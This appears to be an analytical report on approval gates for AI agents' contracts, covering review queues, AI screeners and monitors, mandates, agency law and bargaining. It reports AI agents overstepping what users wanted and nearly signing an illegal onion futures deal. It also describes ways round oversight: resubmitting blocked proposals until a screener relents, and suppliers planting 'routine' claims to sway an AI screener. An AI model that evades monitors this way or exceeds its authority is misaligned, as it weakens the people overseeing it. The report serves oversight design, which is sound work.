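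More time wouldn't help reviewers catch every error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors present in a document from errors of omission. A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but nothing in the document points to what is missing, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find it. If the agent's proposal leaves out the monthly cloud offer, a short search for other offers would be more useful than a second reading.

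### When the approver shares the agent's mistakes

An AI approver doesn't get tired, but it may have the same weaknesses as the agent it reviews. One example is Seymour Cash, the AI "CEO" in the second phase of Project Vend. Anthropic and Andon Labs added it partly because Claudius, the agent that ran the shop, had been giving customers too many discounts and free items. Seymour Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

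Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half under Seymour Cash, the shop's AI CEO. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount would have given up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its CEO.

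The two agents also nearly made an illegal commitment. An employee asked whether Claudius would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal.

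A real proposal for a future commitment, involving only $260 of onions, passed an approval gate with no objection. Anthropic attributes the CEO agent's blind spots to both agents running on the same underlying model. If that is right, their mistakes are correlated, so when one agent gets something wrong, the other is more likely to get it wrong too. This episode alone doesn't prove that explanation, because a different model or a human manager might not have heard of the Onion Futures Act either.

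An AI approver whose errors are correlated with the agent's can look better in tests than it is in practice. Suppose it catches 80% of bad contracts written by outsiders, but half of the agent's own bad contracts come from a weakness they share. If the approver misses all of those and 20% of the rest, it catches only 40% of the agent's bad contracts. Using three copies of the approver would still miss at least half, while three approvers with independent errors and 80% catch rates would together miss fewer than 1%.

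The auto mode experiment can't show how serious this problem is. The classifier is also a Claude model, but the experiment tested it on planted dangerous commands rather than Claude Code's own mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more relevant test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

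Giving the approver different information can reduce shared errors. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included the explanations and tool results. For a contract, an AI approver could review the terms and the company's instructions without the agent's case for signing.

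In the auto mode experiment, requiring approval from both the AI classifier and a human tester would have raised the catch rate from 89%, with the classifier alone, to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed were harder to recognise.

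In the court study, students working with the AI assistant were slightly more accurate on most requirements than students alone or the assistant alone. Worledge and colleagues think the students and the assistant may make different mistakes, though the advantage over the assistant alone could be due to chance.

Project Vend also suggests that improving proposals can work better than adding an approver. Anthropic had more success when it made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. A company could similarly require its agent to get a monthly price before proposing any contract longer than a year.

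### Measuring a company's own reviewers

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people review contracts drafted by AI agents, or commitments that last several years. Existing studies cover commands, small purchases and court files, and their catch rates differ too much for a company to confidently use one as its own estimate.

A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad proposals by copying the method of the auto mode experiment. It would occasionally slip a bad contract into the proposals that a manager reviews, with a safeguard so that approving the contract doesn't sign it. The planted contracts should contain mistakes like those the agent really makes, including omissions, or the manager may learn to recognise the fakes.

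Small samples give only rough estimates. A manager who refuses 10 of 20 planted contracts probably has a catch rate between 27% and 73%. Even the low end would justify reviewing the 36-month contract, since review pays for itself at a catch rate of about 11%. If the manager approved 26 planted contracts in a row, the company could be fairly sure that the catch rate was below 11% and that review cost more than it saved.

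## What happens when agents propose faster than people can review

A reviewer can read only so many contracts in a week. A company can double its number of agents in minutes, but it may need months to find and train another reviewer. When agents propose contracts faster than people can review them, the company has to let contracts wait, spend less time on each, or let some through unread.

### How a queue forms

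The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes proposals in the order they arrive. Proposals arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. Review times are also random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and the reviewer can complete an average of μ an hour. As long as μ is larger than λ, the average time from proposal to decision is:

1 ÷ (μ − λ)

This includes both the wait for review and the review itself, according to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare. The table gives the results for a reviewer who can handle four proposals an hour.

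| Proposals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours | 19 |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours | 39 |
| 4 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A reviewer who can check four proposals an hour keeps up on average when 3.8 arrive each hour, but a quiet half-hour in the morning can't be used for the six proposals that arrive together after lunch. The less spare time the reviewer has, the longer each busy spell takes to clear. When four arrive each hour, the reviewer has no spare time, so the backlog keeps growing.

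*Queuing Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Rochester, calls random arrivals a reasonable assumption but considers this pattern of review times less reasonable and useful mainly for simplifying the mathematics. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the average turnaround time at 3.8 arrivals an hour would fall from five hours to about 2.6. However, agents could make the queue longer than the model predicts, because several may react to the same price change at once. Forty proposals submitted at 09:00 would take the reviewer ten hours, even if no others arrived that day.

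The formula counts only the hours when the reviewer is at work. If the office is open from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, a proposal made at 18:00 on Friday waits 63 hours before anyone can look at it at 09:00 on Monday. For the 36-month cloud contract, that wait costs about $260 in higher monthly charges if the offer stays open, but the company loses the offer if it expires on Sunday.

Agents can also submit proposals around the clock. A reviewer who handles four an hour gets through 180 in a 45-hour week, so the reviewer can keep up only if agents average no more than about 1.07 proposals an hour. Even at exactly one an hour, 63 proposals would be waiting on Monday morning, and the reviewer wouldn't catch up until Thursday evening.

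### How much agents already do

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

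A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that these go through further automated review, and that only about 50 of the most serious reach a person. Anthropic would have needed about 14,000 people working 45 hours a week to spend just ten seconds on each of the billion decisions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

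*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about human reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. A colleague usually reviews it before anyone merges it, so the process works much like an approval gate.

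By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The way they reviewed also changed.

| Share of pull requests with: | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
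| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing its human reviewers, who hadn't become faster.

Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures would miss problems that take longer to appear, which are the main worry with a three-year contract. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

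Other developers report similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations and finds that, among people who run fleets of agents, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, warns that the extra volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbids humans from reviewing code.

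### Many actions, few long commitments

Agents probably read files far more often than they sign leases, though both count as actions. Nobody appears to have published a count of the long-term commitments agents make. The Decoder reports that industries other than software are only beginning to try agents, so the number may still be small.

If one in a million of the decisions at Anthropic had been a long-term commitment, there would have been about 1,000 such commitments a month. If each took a manager three hours to review, the company would need about 15 full-time managers, which a business running 30,000 agents can afford. A shop like Andon Market might have one lease and a few annual contracts, which its founders could read in a day or two.

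A gate for every irreversible action would be much harder to staff. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If that share applied to the same billion decisions, reviewers would receive eight million proposals a month.

Proposals for long commitments could still overwhelm a reviewer if agents submit many of them for each contract they sign. An agent negotiating with five cloud providers might submit a new proposal every time one of them changes its price. The company can limit this by allowing each agent only one or two pending proposals per need, so the agent has to choose the best offers before asking for approval.

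### Raising the threshold

A company can shorten a long review queue by sending fewer proposals to the gate. The review test earlier in this report assumed a fixed delay of one week, but the delay depends on how many proposals the company sends.

A manager who needs three hours to review each contract can review 15 in a 45-hour week. If 13 arrive each week, the average contract takes half a week, for a total of 6.5 weeks. If 14 arrive, the average contract takes a full week, for a total of 14 weeks. The extra contract adds 7.5 weeks of delay, most of it to other contracts. If each week of delay costs $700, that adds up to $5,250.

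Reviewing the 36-month cloud contract is worth $6,000, which still just covers this cost and the manager's time. But if a contract only just passes the original test, with a review worth $1,300, adding it to the queue would leave the company worse off. The threshold should therefore be higher when reviewers are almost fully booked.

If the system automatically raises the threshold when the queue grows, more bad contracts get through when the company is busiest. Someone who wanted an agent to sign a bad contract could also flood the queue with harmless proposals until the threshold rose. It would be safer for a person to review the threshold every month or so.

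Reading urgent or expensive proposals first helps protect them from delay, but it doesn't shorten the average wait unless they are also quicker to read. The others wait longer, and reviewers may never get to them.

### More reviewers and larger batches

Adding a second reviewer can greatly shorten waits when the first is almost fully occupied. If 3.8 proposals arrive an hour and each reviewer can handle four, the average time to a decision falls from five hours with one reviewer to about 19 minutes with two. The reviewers should share one queue, because if arrivals doubled to 7.6 an hour, decisions would take about 2.6 hours on average with a shared queue and five hours with two separate ones.

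A company can add more reviewers, but each one needs to know the company's plans, and the company can easily cancel out the benefit by adding more agents. Reviewers may also disagree, so an agent that can resubmit a refused proposal may eventually reach the most lenient reviewer. The system should therefore send a resubmitted proposal back to the person who refused it, even if the agent has revised it.

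Batch review saves time by handling similar proposals together. Suppose ten contracts use the same supplier's standard terms. If the manager needs two hours to understand the terms and one hour for the details of each contract, reading them together takes 12 hours instead of 30. The manager can also notice when two agents are buying the same thing.

Reviewing contracts in batches saves little time if the contracts have nothing in common. Proposals also wait an average of 3.5 days if the manager reviews them once a week. A single button that approves the whole batch makes it easy to overlook a contract with an unusual renewal clause, particularly for a reviewer who has stopped reading closely. The manager should have to decide on each contract separately, with any differences from the standard terms clearly marked.

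### Screening by AI

An AI screener can read every proposal and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses one to check some of its agents' actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the screener blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, it explains the problem to the agent, which can often find a safer approach without asking the user. The user has to step in at least once in about 7% of chats.

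Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The apparently large improvement is hard to measure because this earlier figure is a share of actions, while the newer one is a share of chats. Gomes and McPeak, who work for Cursor, do not report how many dangerous actions the screener lets through.

A screener can reduce the queue only if it rarely flags good proposals. Suppose agents make 500 proposals a day, 5% of them bad, and a manager can review 36. A screener that flags 80% of the bad ones sends the manager 20 of them. If it also flags 3% of the good ones, the manager receives about 34 proposals a day, and each waits an average of about five working hours for a decision. If it flags 4%, the manager receives 39 and the backlog grows every day.

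In this example, the manager never sees the other five bad proposals. If the manager also refuses only half of the 20 bad ones that arrive, the company catches 10 of 25, or 40%. This is still far better than having the manager review 36 proposals chosen at random, which would catch about one.

Letting the agent revise a blocked proposal could also weaken the screen. Gomes and McPeak found that an early version of the screener sometimes gave different answers to the same case, and treated this as a sign that its instructions were unclear. If a screener blocks a bad contract 80% of the time and its errors are random, an agent that submits the contract three times has a 49% chance of getting it through. The screener should therefore keep a record of earlier attempts and send repeat submissions to a person.

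A supplier might also try to influence the screener, for example by hiding a claim in its offer that the contract is routine. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a language model shouldn't classify risk on its own if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent. AWS would use fixed rules for the final classification and use the language model's output only as advice. A person would still need to enter or check the terms of any contract that is hard for software to read.

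### Standing mandates

A manager can also approve a class of commitments in advance. This standing mandate suits routine purchases because the agent can act immediately and the manager makes one decision instead of hundreds.

AWS recommends limiting each advance approval to a specific operation, and allowing advance approval for the riskiest operations only if a person reconfirms it at regular intervals. People should be able to inspect and withdraw any advance approval. AWS advises against approving all future operations of a given type without limits, since this would remove human oversight from them.

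In the cloud example, a mandate might allow the agent to buy capacity from two named suppliers, for up to $20,000 a month in total, until 31 December. This would let the agent accept the monthly offer at $13,000. It would also let the agent sign the 36-month contract on 30 December, because the mandate's expiry date doesn't limit how long the contracts last. The mandate also needs a date by which every contract must end, or a limit on the total amount the company can't avoid paying.

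A payment mandate can limit a single payment without limiting the whole commitment. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that merchants and payment companies can check. The mandate covers the exact purchase and price if the user is present, or sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, if the user is away. The mandate helps prove that the user authorised a payment, but a limit of $10,000 on the first payment wouldn't stop an agent from committing the user to 35 more. For a subscription, the mandate should also cover the minimum term, the renewal rules and the cost of leaving.

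Even a well-written mandate can become outdated. A manager who authorised monthly purchases in January may learn in March that the product line is closing, but the agent will keep buying until someone withdraws the mandate. A short expiry period reduces the damage, although a manager with 50 mandates to renew each month may start renewing them without reading them.

### Signing first and reviewing later

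Instead of waiting for approval, the agent could sign a contract that the company may cancel within 14 days. The company would get the lower price immediately, and the manager would have two weeks to review the contract. EU law gives consumers a similar right for many online purchases, but businesses generally have to negotiate it.

The right to cancel a contract helps only if someone reviews the contract before that right expires. In the simple queueing model, if the average decision takes a week, about 14% of decisions miss a two-week deadline. If the average rises to two weeks, 37% miss it. Reviewing the contracts with the earliest deadlines first would reduce these shares, and the agent could also cancel automatically if it has received no decision by the last day.

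Provisional acceptance works only if cancelling can restore the earlier state. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't offer the manager two weeks to reconsider. The agent could make the deletion provisional by moving the data to an archive for 30 days, but the archive would need to be outside its control.

### Approving exact terms

The terms can change while a proposal waits. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a new spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. The scan proves who gave the approval, but the employee never agreed to the new order. Tsipursky argues that the system should cancel the approval and ask again.

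One way to enforce this is to calculate a hash of the proposal, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a gateway that holds an agent's request and shows a reviewer who made the request, the reason for it, its exact details and a preview of its effects. The approval applies only to the request with the same hash, and it expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. The design is for agents that manage computer systems, and Podala Narasimha hasn't yet measured how well it works.

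A hash of the whole contract may be too strict, because the contract would have to go back into the queue even if the supplier only corrected a spelling mistake. The company could instead hash only the main terms, including the supplier, length, price, exit cost and renewal rules. But someone could then hide an important change in another clause, so the agent should also report any other differences.

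A manager can avoid some repeat reviews by approving a range. Approval for "36 months at no more than $10,000 a month" would still be valid if the agent negotiated a discount. It would lapse if the supplier lowered the price to $9,500 and extended the term to 48 months, because the total would rise from $360,000 to $456,000.

The company's circumstances can also change while the terms stay the same. An approval based on January's forecast may be wrong by March, so it needs its own expiry date. Tsipursky gives the example of a five-minute approval for a narrowly defined action. A contract may need several days for signatures, but there is little reason for its approval to outlast the offer.

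Approving one proposal should also cancel any others for the same need. Suppose an agent asks two providers for a 36-month contract and sends both offers to the gate. If two reviewers each approve one, the company could owe $720,000 for twice the capacity it needs. The company can also end up with duplicate capacity if the agent buys it month to month while waiting for approval and doesn't cancel it afterward.

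The agent's software also has to keep the proposal available until a reviewer responds. On Amazon's AgentCore platform, for example, a session ends after 15 minutes if the agent stops responding to status checks, so developers need to run the wait in the background. AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer. It also recommends recording the times of the notification and the reply, which would let a company calculate its average waiting time and see a backlog forming.

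### When nobody decides in time

Every proposal needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody has answered by then. Without a deadline, AWS warns, an agent may wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is away. The system can first pass the proposal to a second reviewer or a senior manager. If that person doesn't answer either, the system has to refuse the proposal, keep holding it or let it proceed.

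AWS recommends refusal as the usual default. This makes sense for an action that could be an attack, but the least harmful default for a contract depends on what happens while it awaits review.

| Proposal | Refuse | Keep holding | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month cloud contract, offer stays open | Agent has to propose it again | Costs about $100 a day | Gives up a review worth $6,000 |
| 36-month cloud contract, offer ends tonight for good | Costs $92,400 more than signing, on average | Same as refusing | Cheapest on average |
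| Deleting the only copy of a customer database | Costs a little storage | Costs a little storage | Could cost $500,000 |
| Three-month hire of a refrigerator after a vaccine store breaks down | Vaccines spoil | Vaccines spoil | Costs three months' rent |

If the cloud offer stays open, holding the proposal for review is worthwhile for up to about two months. After that, the delay costs more than the review is worth. If the offer is about to disappear, refusal is the better default only when the chance that the need ends after a year is above about 35%. The table assumes 5%.

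However, letting proposals proceed automatically gives anyone who can delay the reviewer a way past the gate. A supplier might send its worst offer on Friday evening with a Sunday deadline, and an agent that learned which proposals succeed might do the same. The contracts that run out of review time could then be much worse than average, and the 5% estimate would no longer apply. A company that allows automatic approval should therefore set a small monthly limit on the total committed this way. A $360,000 contract would normally exceed that limit, so a company that often receives such offers should pay for someone to be on call at weekends.

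The vaccine example is different because waiting causes damage that nobody can undo. If the refrigerator fails on Friday at 18:00, a 63-hour hold would let the vaccines spoil. The agent should look for the smallest commitment that prevents the damage, such as hiring a refrigerator by the day until Monday. If the only supplier insists on three months, a standing emergency mandate could let the agent accept those terms up to a fixed cost and alert the manager at once.

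## How a gate affects the other party to the agreement

A contract may still bind the company even if the agent skips the gate. Suppose the purchasing agent has a login to the cloud provider's website and accepts the 36-month offer without waiting for a manager. The agent has broken its company's rule, but the provider doesn't know about the rule. Whether the company owes $360,000 then depends largely on what the provider could reasonably believe about the agent's authority.

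### Authority and ratification

Lawyers distinguish between an agent's actual and apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq gives the example of an express instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each. Actual authority can also be implied, as when someone tells an agent to place the regular grocery order every Sunday and leaves it some discretion over how to do so.

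Apparent authority exists when the other party reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, because of something the principal has said or done. If a company has let its agent sign annual contracts for two years and has paid every invoice, the provider has good reason to think the agent can sign another. A limit that only the company knows about doesn't change this. But the agent's assurance that it has permission isn't enough, because the belief has to come from the principal's conduct.

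Giving an agent a title is one kind of conduct that can create apparent authority. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells a framework for limiting agents' authority, argues that an agent called "VP of Procurement" has much wider apparent authority than one called "Junior Clerk", even if both have the same technical limits. Andon Market's website calls Luna the "Owner", so a supplier could reasonably assume that Luna is allowed to sign almost anything.

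A principal can also approve an unauthorised contract afterwards, even without saying so, which lawyers call ratification. If the manager discovers the cloud contract in its second month, reads the terms and lets the company go on using the capacity at $10,000 a month, a court may well treat this as approval. The company has to accept or reject the contract as a whole, so it can't keep the low price and drop the 36-month term. A manager who doesn't want the contract should object as soon as they learn of it and move the company's work elsewhere.

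These rules developed for human agents. According to the Mondaq article, courts had not yet applied them to autonomous AI systems, so nobody can be sure how a judge would treat a commitment that an agent made without the required approval.

### Contracts made by software

Laws on electronic contracts suggest a more direct route to the same result. Nearly every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which gives electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, including simple ordering software. Minnesota's version of section 14 (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*) allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The company therefore can't escape the cloud contract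 merely by showing that no manager saw it.

Section 10 of the Act gives some protection to individuals who make a mistake when dealing with another party's software. They can undo the mistake's effect if the software gave them no chance to correct it, they report it promptly, and they haven't benefited from it. An artist who typed the wrong quantity into an order form run by Luna might be able to use this rule, but Andon Labs couldn't use it to undo a mistake that Luna made.

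The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers attribution in more detail. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted it in 2024, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 5 resembles section 14 of the US Act. Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this.

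In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. This could mean that an internal gate has even less effect on the other party. A company can argue that an employee had no authority to sign, but that argument is harder to make about a tool the company set up and switched on. However, the Model Law leaves existing agency law in place and doesn't settle who is liable for the result.

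Countries can also adopt an optional article 8, which stops the other party from relying on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. Thoughtworks reports that Luna once tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of an error with a vendor form. A painter there who received an offer to decorate a shop in San Francisco would have good reason to suspect a mistake.

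The 36-month cloud contract would probably fail both parts of this test. Long contracts are an ordinary way to buy computing capacity, so nothing about the order would alert the provider. The company would also struggle to show that it couldn't have expected the agent to sign one. The gate might even count against the company, because setting one up for long contracts suggests that it expects its agent to propose them.

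### Making the gate count outside the company

The simplest remedy is to tell suppliers about the limit. If the company writes to a supplier that its purchasing agent can't agree to more than 12 months, the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that it can. But a supplier the agent has just found won't have received the letter. Suppliers can also reasonably doubt that the limit still applies if the company keeps paying for contracts that break it.

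A clause such as "subject to approval by the head of purchasing" reaches every supplier because it is part of the agent's messages. Thoughtworks recommends that the company's software add such notices automatically, so that the agent can't leave them out. The clause has to appear before the parties agree, and it should make clear that no contract exists until the approval arrives. It is little use on a website where the agent can only click "Accept", because there is nowhere to put the condition.

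The company can also keep signing credentials away from the agent. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which a separate gateway holds the private keys, passwords and certificates. The agent receives permission for particular tasks but never a credential it could copy. High-risk actions such as transferring money can require a person's confirmation.

If the approving manager controls the signing key in a system like this, the agent can negotiate the cloud contract but can't complete it, even if the provider never reads a notice. The agent can still make promises by email or telephone, as Andon Market's telephone agent did when it promised to call customers back. An exchange of emails can sometimes form a contract, so a company should combine control of the key with a notice.

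With regular suppliers, agreeing on the procedure in advance may be the most reliable method. Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to such agreements, so the company and the provider could decide that an order for more than 12 months counts as the company's only if a named manager has signed it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for businesses that use automated contracting, and the European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

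Suppliers also have reason to want proof of approval, because a merchant may have to bear the loss from a disputed card payment unless it can show that the cardholder authorised the payment. The Mondaq article warns that merchants may respond by blocking purchases by AI agents. Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare are developing credentials that distinguish known agents from other bots, but a supplier that knows whose agent it is dealing with still doesn't know whether the agent may sign a three-year contract. A manager's signature confirms that it may, so a gate can make suppliers more willing to agree to large contracts with an agent.

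### Bargaining with tied hands

A gate that the other party knows about also changes the negotiation. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer can make the claim true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. The seller then has to take the lower price or lose the sale.

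An approving body can strengthen an agent's bargaining position by limiting what the agent can agree to. Schelling imagined a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for several months. The seller gains nothing by pressing the agent, who has no power to offer more. This works only if the seller knows about the limit, believes that it can't change in time and hasn't already made a binding demand of their own.

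*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) applied similar reasoning to international agreements. Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates with other countries while needing approval at home, for example from a legislature. He called the set of agreements that would win this approval the "win-set". A government with a small win-set can refuse concessions by pointing to its legislature. However, a small win-set makes it more likely that no agreement will satisfy both countries, or that a government will sign a deal and then fail to get it approved.

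Suppose a contract is worth a total of 100, which the company and the provider would normally split equally. If the provider knows that the company's approving body will reject anything below 70, it can accept 30 or refuse the deal. It will accept if its best alternative is worth less than 30, and the company then gets 20 more than it would have without the gate. If the provider could earn 35 from another customer, it will refuse, and the company loses the 50 it would otherwise have had. Demanding 70 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing the deal is below about 29%.

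The company rarely knows how good the provider's alternatives are. The table shows the company's average result if it knows only the range of their possible values, every value in that range is equally likely, and the company gets nothing without a deal.

| Least the approving body accepts | Left for the provider | Company's average, alternative between 0 and 40 | Company's average, alternative between 0 and 50 |
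|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| 70 | 30 | 52.5 | 42 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 32 |

A limit of 60 is the best of these in the first case, but in the second case any demand above an equal split makes the company worse off. Even a small error about the provider's alternatives can therefore cause the company to lose money from a limit it expected to be profitable.

Suppose the company announces that it won't approve the 36-month contract at more than $9,500 a month. If the provider agrees, the company saves $18,000 over the term. If the provider refuses and the company has to buy by the month for all 36 months, it pays $108,000 more than under the original offer. The announcement saves money on average only if the chance of refusal is below about 14%.

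The provider also has to believe that the limit will hold. Once the agent brings back a contract at $10,000, a manager who prefers that contract to none has good reason to approve it. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel it. The board in Schelling's example was harder to get around because it couldn't meet. A manager who answers the telephone within an hour is useful for reviewing contracts, but being so easy to reach gives the agent a weaker reason for refusing to bargain.

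A company's limit is more believable if giving way would be expensive. Schelling observed that a negotiator in many similar negotiations can say that a concession to one party would lead the others to demand the same. This could work for a company whose agents are negotiating with 50 suppliers at once, as long as those suppliers would hear about the concession. An instruction to an AI agent is much weaker evidence of a firm limit, because the company could rewrite it in a minute.

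*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) presents a mathematical model of bargaining in which backing down carries a penalty. The parties either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and waste time before one of them accepts the penalty and backs down. A company that uses its gate as a bargaining tool should therefore expect some deals to take longer, even if it eventually closes them.

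Most companies will introduce a gate to catch bad contracts, and a manager who checks only for those will approve a fair deal, so the gate gives the company little bargaining advantage. It can even be a disadvantage if the provider learns how much the manager will accept. For example, if the manager has approved up to $10,000 a month for a three-year contract and the provider would have sold at $9,000, showing the provider the approval could cost the company $36,000. The company should announce a limit only if that limit is tougher than the terms it expects to get.

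### Keeping an offer open

While a manager reviews the cloud contract, the provider has to decide whether to hold its price. If it does, the company has a free option to buy at $10,000 a month at the end of the week.

Suppose the market price is equally likely to rise or fall by $200 a month during the week. If it rises, the company accepts the old offer and saves $7,200 over 36 months. If it falls, the company asks for the new price. Holding the offer open therefore costs the provider an average of $3,600. The provider may also have to keep the capacity free while other customers want it.

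The provider can charge for holding its price while the company reviews the agreement, give the company less time, or refuse to hold the price at all. In the US and England, a seller can usually withdraw an offer before anyone accepts it, even after promising to keep it open, unless the buyer has paid for that promise. A company that needs a week for its reviews may therefore have to pay the provider to keep the offer open that long.

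A $3,600 fee wouldn't necessarily leave the company worse off, because the chance to choose the lower price is worth $3,600 on average. But the company benefits only if the agent checks the market again before the contract is signed. If the system signs at $10,000 as soon as the manager approves, the company has paid for a choice it never uses.

Short deadlines favour agents without gates. If two companies want the last block of capacity, the one whose agent can sign immediately will usually get it. A provider might also offer a discount for an immediate signature. By the earlier estimates, reviewing the 36-month contract is worth a net $4,700, so the company should give up the review only for a discount of more than about $130 a month. It should require a larger discount if providers with something to hide are especially likely to press for a quick answer.

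A standing mandate, given before the negotiation begins, removes much of this disadvantage for routine purchases. It helps less with an unusual contract, where a careful review matters most.

### Commitment races

If making a binding commitment brings an advantage, agents may compete to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent will give in to a credible demand if it expects resisting to turn out worse, however unfair the demand is. Other agents therefore have a reason to make demands that they can't withdraw, and to make them before anyone else does.

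Kokotajlo uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. The outcome depends on who learns of the other's commitment before choosing, not necessarily on who committed first.

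The race also pushes agents to commit before they have thought carefully. One objection is that a very intelligent agent would foresee this and wait. Kokotajlo replies that waiting is better for the group, but each agent still gains by committing a little earlier than the others. Another objection is that damaging fights of this kind are fairly rare among people. He answers that software may be able to alter its own code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and may care less about its reputation.

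Kokotajlo presents his claims as tentative and writes mainly about AI systems far more powerful than a purchasing agent. The problem is unsolved even in theory. The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now makes a weaker claim.

A version of the race could still occur between agents of ordinary companies. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock in a demand for 60% of something they both want. Because each takes time to verify the other's commitment, both may lock in their demands before they notice the conflict.

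Suppose two companies' agents are dividing a value of 100. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or wait, and neither can see the other's choice before making its own. If both wait, each gets 50.

| | B locks in 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | Nobody gets anything | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| **A waits** | A gets 40, B gets 60 | Each gets 50 |

If neither agent has a gate and both reason the same way, each locks in its demand 20% of the time. At that rate, neither can do better by locking in more or less often. Both lock in their demands in 4% of negotiations, and each company gets an average of 48.

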